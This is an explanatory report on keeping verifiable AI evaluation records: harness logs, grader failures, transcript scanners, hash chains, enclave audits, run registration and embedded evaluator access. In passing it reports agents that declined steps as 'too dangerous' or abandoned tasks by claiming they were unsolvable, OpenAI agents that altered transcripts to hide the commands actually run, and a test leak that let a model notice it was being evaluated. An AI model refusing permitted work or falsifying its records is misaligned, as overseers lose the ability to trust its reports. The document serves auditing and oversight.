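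Verma divides an evaluation into four stages, and a fault at any of them can change the result even if the model stays the same. Identity covers the model, prompt and data that the evaluator tested. Execution is how the software produced the outputs. Scoring is how the outputs became marks, and claim review checks whether the evidence supports the published sentence. The design below follows roughly the same order. Its main example is Inspect, the AISI harness that METR switched to in January 2026. Inspect writes a log whenever it runs a benchmark, and AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the log's fields.

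### Before the run

The record should identify the tasks and their answer key by version and by hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. Inspect stores the dataset's name, location, size and task IDs, but has no field for a version or a hash. It also copies each question and its reference answer into the log, so a reader can see which key the grader used, but not whether the benchmark's authors had already corrected that key. An evaluator can add the version and hash to the log as extra metadata.

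Each task also needs a permanent ID. If a run is interrupted, Inspect can resume it in a new log and reuse the finished tasks, which it matches by ID. AISI's *Log Files* warns that this matching goes wrong if the evaluator relied on automatic numbering and then shuffled the tasks in a way that Inspect doesn't detect. Answers could then end up attached to the wrong questions, much as labels ended up on the wrong patients at Duke.

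The record needs a model identifier that always refers to the same weights. Verma proposes an automatic check that rejects any run whose record uses a label such as "main", which refers to whatever version is newest. For a model hosted by a company, the closest substitute is the most specific name available, along with the provider, web address and date. The recorded settings should include temperature and all limits on tokens, messages and time. Inspect also logs changes people make to the settings during a run, including the old and new values and who made each change, when and why.

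Inspect records the evaluation code's Git commit, which identifies a stored version of the code, and adds a "dirty" flag if the folder contained uncommitted changes. In that case, the commit does not fully identify the code that ran, and the evaluator should save a copy of the changes. The record should also include the version of Inspect, because logging software has bugs. AISI has fixed one that made some damaged logs look empty and another that dropped part of the results when converting certain logs.

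Finally, the evaluator should write down the planned analysis: the main statistic, the number of attempts per task, and the rules for excluding a run. Inspect lets a benchmark's author declare a headline metric in advance, and the rest can go into a dated document.

The record should also include the choices that automated systems make before a run. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou et al., 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a set of benchmarks, downloads the data, runs the tests and writes a report. In the paper's example, a user asks about broad general knowledge and some light reasoning, and the system proposes several benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. For another, TruthfulQA, it uses the validation questions because the dataset has no separate test questions. Human evaluators often make such choices without writing them down. One-Eval stores the reasons for its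 choices, and the user can edit the plan before it runs. However, the configuration in the paper identifies a dataset by its name or file path, without a version, so One-Eval seems to have the same gap as Inspect.

### During each task

The log should contain the exact text that reached the model, including the instructions, worked examples and tool descriptions that the harness added. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the user's original request and the prompt the model received, so a reviewer can see what the software changed. Inspect stores the whole conversation, but by default it stores the raw requests to the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. This is enough to check the format, and an evaluator who suspects an intermittent fault can log every call.

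The record should contain the arguments, complete result and time of each tool call. Results are easy to neglect, but they are also part of the model's input. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. Its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later.

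The log should also record why the agent stopped, since a limit, an error and a refusal can all result in a score of zero. The Inspect framework records which limit ended a task and the value of that limit. It also keeps the errors from retried attempts, so a reader can tell a pass without errors from one that followed two crashes.

The last item is the output, which for a question is the full reply. An agent's output can also include the files or database entries it changed, and a grader that checks these cannot re-score the run from the transcript alone. Inspect's documentation lists no field for a copy of the files an agent leaves in its sandbox, the isolated computer it works on. An evaluator who might want to grade these files again has to save them separately.

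### Grading

An evaluation record should include, with each score, the grader's version, the text it graded, the answer it extracted and the reason for the score. If the grader is a language model, the record also needs the model's name and instructions. The Inspect framework has fields for the extracted answer and an explanation next to each score.

A grader can also fail to produce a mark. When Inspect cannot parse a model grader's verdict, it leaves the task unscored and records the reason as "grader_failed", according to AISI's *Scoring Policy*. Unscored tasks don't count towards the average. Suppose a model answers 360 of 500 questions correctly and the grader fails on 40 others. The reported accuracy is 360/460, or 78 percent, but it would be 72 percent if the 40 counted as wrong. Inspect stores the numbers of scored and unscored tasks, and a report should include both.

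If the grading rule was wrong, evaluators can re-score the stored outputs. AISI's *Scoring Workflow* lets them either add the new scores to the old ones or overwrite them. Adding is safer because a reader can then compare the two sets task by task. AISI's *inspect score* specifies that, in either case, Inspect leaves the original log file unchanged unless the evaluator specifies otherwise.

If only a few scores are wrong, the evaluator can edit them individually in Inspect. She enters her name, the new score and the reason. Inspect keeps the original score, adds the edit to the task's history and recalculates the average. This creates an audit trail for the scores, but it depends on honest use, because the editor can type any name and anyone who can write to the file can also change the history.

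### From the log to the published number

The harness's log ends before anyone writes the report, so the evaluator has to link the published numbers to the logs. A simple way is to keep a table with one row for each number, listing the script that calculated it, the script's commit, the IDs of the logs the script read, and the runs or tasks it left out, with the reason for each. AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn logs into tables and automatically include the evaluation and task IDs, so a script can keep those IDs with the data until the final calculation.

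The record should list every run the evaluator started, including any that crashed or that she cancelled, so that readers can see whether she chose the published run from several. When someone invalidates a task in a finished log, Inspect stores the time and can also store who did it and why.

Verma wants every published table or figure to refer to a run ID, but an ID is not enough without the run record. His own book attributes its two conflicting GSM8K accuracies to studies E1 and E2 but comes without their run records, so a reader cannot compare the two studies field by field.

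*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published results and maps each one to a path with up to five levels. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to a family of benchmarks (MATH), a collection (Artificial Analysis), a benchmark (MATH-500), a subset (advanced math) and a metric (accuracy). The path shows that the score covers one subset of one version of MATH, which is not clear from the original sentence.

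Ghosh and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the token limit, was missing. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half the cases. Readers will struggle to explain such differences without the settings. The figures describe published reports, so some evaluators may have complete records they did not release.

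The designs are more useful together than separately. One-Eval is strongest on choices made before a run, Inspect on the run and its grading, and Evaluation Cards on comparing published results. Verma's claim review covers whether the result supports the conclusion, which the other three largely leave to people. In his example of two models tested on the same engine, the result may show which one performs better, but not which part of its design is responsible.

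### Tracing one sentence to a tool error

Suppose a company's safety report contains this sentence: "The model solved 11 of 40 network-intrusion tasks (27.5 percent), below our 30 percent threshold for extra safeguards." A reviewer with the company's records wants to know whether problems with the test caused any of the 29 failures.

| Starting point | Identifier followed | What the reviewer finds |
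|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the report | Claim C-07 | A row naming one script and one log |
| Row C-07 | Commit 4e1b | The script, which averages 40 marks and excludes none |
| Row C-07 | Evaluation ID E-512 | The log, with all 40 tasks finished |
| Log E-512 | Task ID net-23, attempt 1 | A mark of 0, because the agent submitted no password |
| Transcript of net-23 | Message M12 | The result of a tool call: "nmap: command not found" |
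| Log E-512 | Hash of the software image | An image built without nmap, a program that scans networks |

She can find net-23 without reading all 29 failed transcripts. Dubois and colleagues provide a short program that searches tool results for commands the computer could not find and returns the message number, the command and the tool. In this example, it finds one such error in the 40 transcripts.

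The agent might have failed even if nmap had been installed. Re-scoring cannot settle this, so the evaluator has to add nmap and run the task again. She should run it only once, as in the original test. If she also reran the other 28 failures, the model would get a second chance at tasks it had failed fairly, and its score could rise by luck.

If the agent now passes, the score becomes 12 of 40, or exactly 30 percent, and is no longer below the threshold. A single missing program would have changed a decision about safeguards. The trace also shows that the original score of 27.5 percent was not good evidence that the model's true success rate was below 30 percent, because the standard error with 40 tasks is about 7 percentage points.

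### Reading the logs

HAL's 2.5 billion tokens are about 1.9 billion words, if a token is three-quarters of a word. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need nearly six hours to read an average transcript and 125,000 hours, or more than 60 working years, to read them all. At $50 an hour, reading them all would cost over $6 million, compared with about $40,000 for the runs.

A language model can read HAL's logs for much less. One pass would cost $2,500 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source program for this work. It runs "scanners", which are either fixed search rules or instructions to a language model, once on each transcript in a set. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a scanner's results can include references to the relevant messages, so a person can check them.

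Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from AISI, METR and the US government's AI testing centre, set out seven steps for such an analysis. They illustrate the steps with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges on which a model had scored unexpectedly low.

1. **Define the purpose.** They wanted to know whether they could trust the low score.
2. **Organise the logs.** They removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
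3. **Explore.** They read a sample and found agents that declined steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrased them in different ways.
4. **Refine the question.** They now asked whether refusals had caused failures, and listed signs of a refusal.
5. **Build a scanner.** They wrote instructions for a language model to place each transcript in one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.
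6. **Validate it.** They compared its labels with a researcher's labels on 400 transcripts.
7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals by model. An evaluator could also rerun the affected tasks.

Removing incomplete runs needs care when the question is whether the test worked. A faulty tool may crash a run, so removing that run can remove evidence of the fault. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that whether to remove incomplete runs depends on the purpose of the analysis.

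The scanner's labels matched the researcher's in 99 percent of cases, though the paper is unclear about whether the scanner was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers then found that some agents had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and rechecked the scanner against the same set. Checking it on transcripts not used in the revision would have given stronger evidence. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. Finding faulty τ-Bench tasks is harder, and the models that Kirgis and colleagues used for it made more mistakes.

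Dubois and colleagues recommend checking transcripts that the scanner did not flag, but the sample must be large to rule out many missed cases. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and a person reads 300 of the others and finds no missed cases. The rate of missed cases could still be as high as 1 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. At that rate, the scanner would have missed 99 cases, about as many as it flagged.

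Some scanners start doing the task in the transcript instead of assessing the transcript, and others report text that isn't in it. Asking a scanner for an explanation and a cited passage before its verdict reduces these errors and the time a person needs to check the verdict. A scanner is a kind of grader, so the record should also include its model, instructions and output. If the model changes, the scanner needs to be validated again.

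### Storage, formats and hidden information

Storage cost is the weakest objection to keeping full logs. At about four characters per token, 2.5 billion tokens take up 10 gigabytes. At an assumed 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost $3 a year.

Real logs can be much larger because an agent sends its whole history to the model at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the 100 requests together contain about 5 million. A log that stored every request in full would be about 50 times as large as the transcript. Storing even 500 gigabytes would cost only $150 a year, less than half a percent of what HAL's runs cost. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the file, which AISI says typically makes logs of agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. Screenshots take up more space than text, but an evaluator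 can leave them out.

Incompatible formats are a bigger nuisance. Harnesses name and arrange their fields differently, and reports may call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Converters solve part of the problem, though they cannot restore settings that nobody recorded. Every Eval Ever, a public collection that supplies data to Evaluation Cards, can import logs from Inspect and two other common harnesses. Transluce, the organisation behind Docent, provides a converter for Inspect logs that keeps the raw scoring data. Evaluators should still keep the original file, because conversion can lose information, as the bug in Inspect showed.

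Companies that host models often return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. The log should state whether the evaluator received the full reasoning, a summary or none, so that a reader doesn't mistake a summary for the full text. Without the full reasoning, a reader may not learn why an agent chose an action. But the messages, tool calls and results remain, and they were enough to find the missing program in the invented trace. Even the full reasoning can mislead. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

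A provider may also change a model without changing its name, as Together AI did during HAL's runs. Inspect's logs include the IDs that most major providers assign to requests and responses, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular reply, but she depends on the provider to answer truthfully.

She can also test for a change herself by running a fixed set of questions before and after the evaluation. With 400 questions and an accuracy of about 80 percent, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so she would reliably notice only fairly large changes. Comparing the answers question by question can detect smaller changes. Verma recommends counting how many went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, because the two can cancel out in the average.

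### A smaller record for a small evaluation

A researcher who asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions on her own computer doesn't need everything described above. Most of the optional items matter only for particular kinds of investigation.

| Item left out | What she loses |
|---|---|
| Raw requests between harness and model | Proof that the model received what the harness was meant to send |
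| Time of each action | A way to match the log with outside records |
| Hardware and driver details | An explanation for small differences between machines |
| Request order, batches and cache state | The chance to reproduce every reply word for word |
| Separate record of a fixed grading rule | Very little, if the code version identifies the rule |
| Planned analysis | Evidence that she chose the statistic before seeing the scores |

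An evaluator should keep the questions as the model received them, the answer key, the full replies, the mark for each reply, the reason each reply ended, the model version, the settings and the code version. At 500 tokens per reply, 100 replies take up about 200 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. An evaluator who can save only one thing besides the score should save the replies, so that they can be re-scored.

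## Keeping evaluation records honest and open to review

Most evaluation logs are ordinary files on the evaluator's own computers, so anyone who can write to them can change a score without leaving a trace. A simple cryptographic method makes such changes detectable, as long as someone outside the organisation keeps a short code. Guarding against false entries and missing runs is harder, as is deciding who may read the records.

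### A chain of three entries

A hash, the short code computed from a file's contents, can serve as the fingerprint of any record. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is entry number i, h_i is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand, but a toy function shows the principle. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds 17 times the new entry, divides the sum by 997 and keeps the remainder.

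Suppose a company runs the invented 40-task intrusion test on three versions of a model, which solve 14, 15 and 11 tasks. If the chain starts from 1, the first fingerprint is 31 × 1 + 17 × 14 = 269. The second is 618, the remainder when 31 × 269 + 17 × 15 = 8,594 is divided by 997. The same calculation gives 402 for the third. An employee later changes the 15 to a 10.

| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Altered score | Recomputed fingerprint |
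|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 269 | 14 | 269 |
| 2 | 15 | 618 | 10 | 533 |
| 3 | 11 | 402 | 11 | 758 |

If he changes only the score, a reviewer who recomputes the chain gets 533 for the second entry, while the file has 618. If he also changes 618 to 533, the third entry no longer matches, because recomputing it from 533 gives 758, while the file has 402.

He can replace the 402 too. The chain then runs 269, 533, 758. Every link is correct, and nothing in the file distinguishes the chain from an unaltered one. A computer can rebuild even a very long chain quickly. He can also delete the last entry, leaving a shorter but valid chain.

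The company can rule this out by giving its latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a public timestamping service. An outsider who holds the number 402 will notice that the rebuilt chain ends in 758. With the toy function, a forger could find a different set of scores whose chain also ends in 402, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

One fingerprint covers every earlier entry and reveals nothing about them unless an entry is easy to guess. For example, a score out of 40 has only 41 possible values, so someone who knew the previous fingerprint could try them all. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this.

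A fingerprint protects entries only once it has left the company. If the company sends one every midnight, it can still rewrite that day's entries until then. A fingerprint is also less useful than a full copy. If the Moscow laboratory had deposited a fingerprint of its database every night, WADA could have proved that somebody altered the database, but it could not have used the fingerprints to recover the deleted results.

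### An audit trail for language models

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use a hash chain to record a model's whole history, from its training data to its use by customers. Their design has three layers:

1. **Capture.** Small programs attached to existing software create an event when, for example, a training run starts, an evaluation finishes or an engineer changes the prompt of a deployed system. Managers add their own decisions, such as approving a release or waiving a normal control, with their reasons.
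2. **Store.** The system adds each event to the end of a file, with the time, the person or program responsible, the IDs of the model and data, and the two fingerprints that link it to the chain.
3. **Use.** An auditor recomputes the chain to check it, then filters the events by model, dataset or date.

They give the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators could look up which version of the model was running that day, which prompt it had and who approved it, instead of searching through emails. For an evaluator, the record of approval is probably the most useful addition, because it can show which decision somebody based on a score.

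Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version in Python. Its checking program reports how many events it examined and where the first mismatch is. They write that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but this is true only if an outsider holds a fingerprint. Their version lacks outside timestamps and digital signatures, which they mention as options for stronger systems. Its evaluation events contain settings and overall metrics, so an evaluator who wants to trace a single answer would have to add the full log's fingerprint.

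### Running the test in protected hardware

A hash chain can't show that a score came from the model and test named beside it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove this even when the developer won't hand over the model and the auditor won't reveal the questions. The benchmark runs in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory that the computer's owner cannot read or alter.

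1. The enclave starts from a published software image. The chip signs a statement that identifies the image, using a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the questions and the test code in the same way.
3. The enclave runs the test and calculates a score.
4. It publishes the score in a public log, together with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.

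A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can get proof that each reply came from the model that received that score. This would reveal whether a developer had tested one model and sold another.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave and the ordinary processor ran a compressed copy of the model, while the graphics processor ran the full version.

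| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these prices, the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the two unprotected machines. For GSM8K's 1,319 questions, with replies of 200 tokens each, the enclave would take about 40 hours and cost $15, while the graphics processor would take 22 minutes and cost 32 cents. That is acceptable for an important result, but an agent that generated 100,000 tokens on one task would need 15 hours for that task alone.

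Schnabl and colleagues expect protected graphics processors to cut the overhead to as little as five times, though they did not test any. Large models need several graphics processors, but in 2025 such protection did not extend across them.

The enclave does not seem to have lowered accuracy. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the difference between 51.4 and 52.6 percent could easily be chance. Schnabl and colleagues say the compressed copy and its shorter context explain the gap to 58.9 percent. An enclave can certify that a developer made the small copy from the full model, but not that the two perform equally well, and here they were 7.5 points apart.

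Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon. Repeating the test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose whom to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model and the questions.

The main drawback for traceability is that only an overall score leaves the enclave. A reader can be sure which model and test produced the score but can't find out which answers the grader rejected. The enclave could also publish a fingerprint of the full log, so that a reviewer who later gained access to the log could confirm it was the original.

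### False entries and missing runs

Neither method shows whether an entry was true when it was recorded. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their transcripts to show one command while the computer ran another. If those transcripts had gone straight into a hash chain, the chain would have preserved the false commands. An enclave would certify a score based on a wrong answer key or a token limit of eight, because it proves only that the agreed code ran on the agreed data. To reduce the risk of false transcripts, an evaluator can use a separate machine, out of the agent's reach, to record the commands that actually ran.

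Evaluation records can also mislead if runs are missing, even when every existing record is accurate. Suppose a model has a 35 percent chance of solving each task in the 40-task intrusion test, and the company must add safeguards if the score reaches 30 percent. A single run has about a 21 percent chance of falling below that threshold by luck. If the company runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score falls below the threshold rises to about 68 percent.

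The enclave makes this somewhat harder, because it publishes the result itself and the developer never sees the questions. But the developer could submit several versions of a model and promote the one that did best. Schnabl and colleagues also don't analyze attacks that cut off communication, and whoever operates the computer might be able to disconnect it before it publishes a bad result.

### Registering runs in advance

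Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling the first patient. If a company never publishes an unfavourable trial, anyone can see from the register that it took place.

An AI evaluator could do the same. Before a run, she would send an independent registry the model's identifier, the version of the tasks, the number of attempts, the main statistic and the rules for excluding a run. The registry would date the entry and give it a number. Afterwards she would have to file a result for every registered run, or the reason it didn't finish. In the example above, readers would see five registered runs and ask about the other four.

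If an evaluation plan is confidential, a company can deposit the plan's fingerprint with the registry and reveal the plan later. The registry then has to publish how many fingerprints each company has deposited. Otherwise a company could deposit fingerprints of a hundred different plans and reveal only the plan that suited its results.

Registration fails if a company first runs the test in private and registers only once it knows the model will do well. This is hard to conceal in a drug trial, which involves hospitals and patients, but a company can test its own model on computers it owns or rents without anyone noticing. One solution is for an outsider to hold the test questions and release them only after registration. Another is to compare the register with the computer supplier's bills or usage records, although this doesn't help if the company owns the computers.

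Evaluators also need to experiment, for instance to test whether a prompt works, and registering every trial run would be a nuisance. They could label these runs exploratory and register only the runs they intend to use as evidence. The exploratory runs would be covered by the record of revisions that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends.

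### Who should be able to read the logs

The best argument for publishing logs is that outsiders find errors evaluators missed. Carlini, who was not on the team that ran CORE-Bench, noticed that its grader rejected correct answers. Fithian could refit METR's time horizons because METR publishes its results for each task. Outsiders may also look for errors that inflate a score, which the evaluator and the developer have less reason to do.

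There are four main objections:

- **Leaked questions.** Published transcripts can cause contamination, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not.
- **Dangerous content.** The transcript of a successful attack on a network is also a set of instructions for repeating it.
- **Trade secrets.** A rival could train its own model on the tested model's reasoning, or copy the scaffold.
- **Privacy.** Logs can contain names, passwords and messages from real people, especially if an agent had internet access.

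These are good reasons to withhold parts of a log, but rarely all of it. Publishing a table with each task's ID, the mark for each attempt, the reason the run stopped and the settings gives away very little. Such a table would have been enough to spot the suspicious τ-Bench tasks on which better agents did worse, though a reviewer would have needed the transcript and the answer key to find out why.

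Evaluators can redact a log so that the removed text can still be checked later. They split the log into messages, add a random number to each and compute its fingerprint. When they remove a message, they leave its fingerprint in place. A regulator who later sees the removed text can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the original. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies that can't share their records could similarly publish signed references and fingerprints without the contents.

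A reader of a redacted evaluation record can't tell whether the evaluator removed a passage because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing, so somebody who doesn't work for the evaluator has to read the full version. When the evaluator is also the developer, that usually means letting outsiders into the company.

### What evaluators asked for and what OpenAI offered

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Executives of six companies then signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an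 AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, be able to talk privately with staff, and be protected from retaliation for unflattering conclusions.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also calls for access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because it happened much earlier in development. The risk also depends on how well a company monitors its models, which a test of the finished model cannot measure. An attested benchmark has the same limit because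 it certifies one model at one moment.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about all these proposals, because if an evaluator can see everything but can't publish what she found, readers have only her word for it.

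OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one is that a developer should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but much less sense for a wrongly calculated score.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. The terms of the agreements differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit and lists its conditions in the most detail.

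| Condition | AI Evaluator Forum's request | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same as senior staff who do similar work | Transluce: a handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Talking to staff | Candid, one-to-one conversations | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI has approved; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
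| Money | No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce: no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Temporary, and only for listed reasons such as privacy and security | Transluce: OpenAI can request removal of any non-public information |
| Access to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce: the board's safety committee gets the unredacted findings |

Transluce acknowledges that this is not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

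Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Altman has not kept his promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

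CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry visiting evaluators could take secrets to rivals. It is therefore reasonable for companies to screen evaluators for security and conflicts of interest. This worry is a weaker reason for companies to choose which employees the evaluators may talk to, because the evaluators are already in the building with access to confidential models.

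When records are checked, what matters most is who selects them. OpenAI chose the transcripts for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so METR had to check for itself how complete they were. OpenAI's new terms for METR, which Mowshowitz quotes, include sampling the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce doesn't specify who will choose the transcripts it reads.

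OpenAI has become more open about its redactions. In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a pilot that began in July, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions, which at least lets readers know that evidence is missing.

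Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule will probably keep some true statements out of the report, but it makes OpenAI answerable for the statements it confirms.

The biggest gap is in what the public can learn about unreleased models. Transluce can test at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can't publish the results. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model of that kind. The board's safety committee would see such findings, so any action on them would depend on people inside OpenAI's structure.

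### Duties and advice in official texts

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act legally requires any company that provides a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including "the results of its evaluation", and to give it to the authorities on request. Open-source models are partly exempt. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (trying to make a model misbehave).

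Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended, as Ojewale and colleagues explain. These logs cover the system in use, so the article doesn't require anyone to keep the log of a benchmark run.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to keep a description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Their reports to the EU's AI Office should include at least five "random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

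Five samples are enough to show what the test looked like, but not to find most grading errors. If a grader misreads 10 percent of the answers, five random samples have a 41 percent chance of including at least one misread answer. If it misreads 1 percent, the chance is 5 percent. The company also draws the samples itself. Under a stricter procedure, the company would first deposit the fingerprint of the full log, and the AI Office would then choose the task numbers.

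California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the safety documents they have to publish. A developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". The documents include summaries of risk assessments, so these requirements can cover evaluation results without extending to every transcript.

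The other official texts are advisory. NIST's January 2026 draft on benchmark evaluations and the International Network's guidance are both voluntary. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, refers evaluators to both and proposes principles for reporting results that apply to developers, governments and independent researchers. Evaluators are not legally required to follow any of the three unless a contract or another rule makes them compulsory.

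US rules for drug trials require a time-stamped trail of changes, but neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor the Californian law has a similar requirement. California does prohibit developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. But if a developer altered a log to support such a statement, a prosecutor might have no unaltered record to compare it with.
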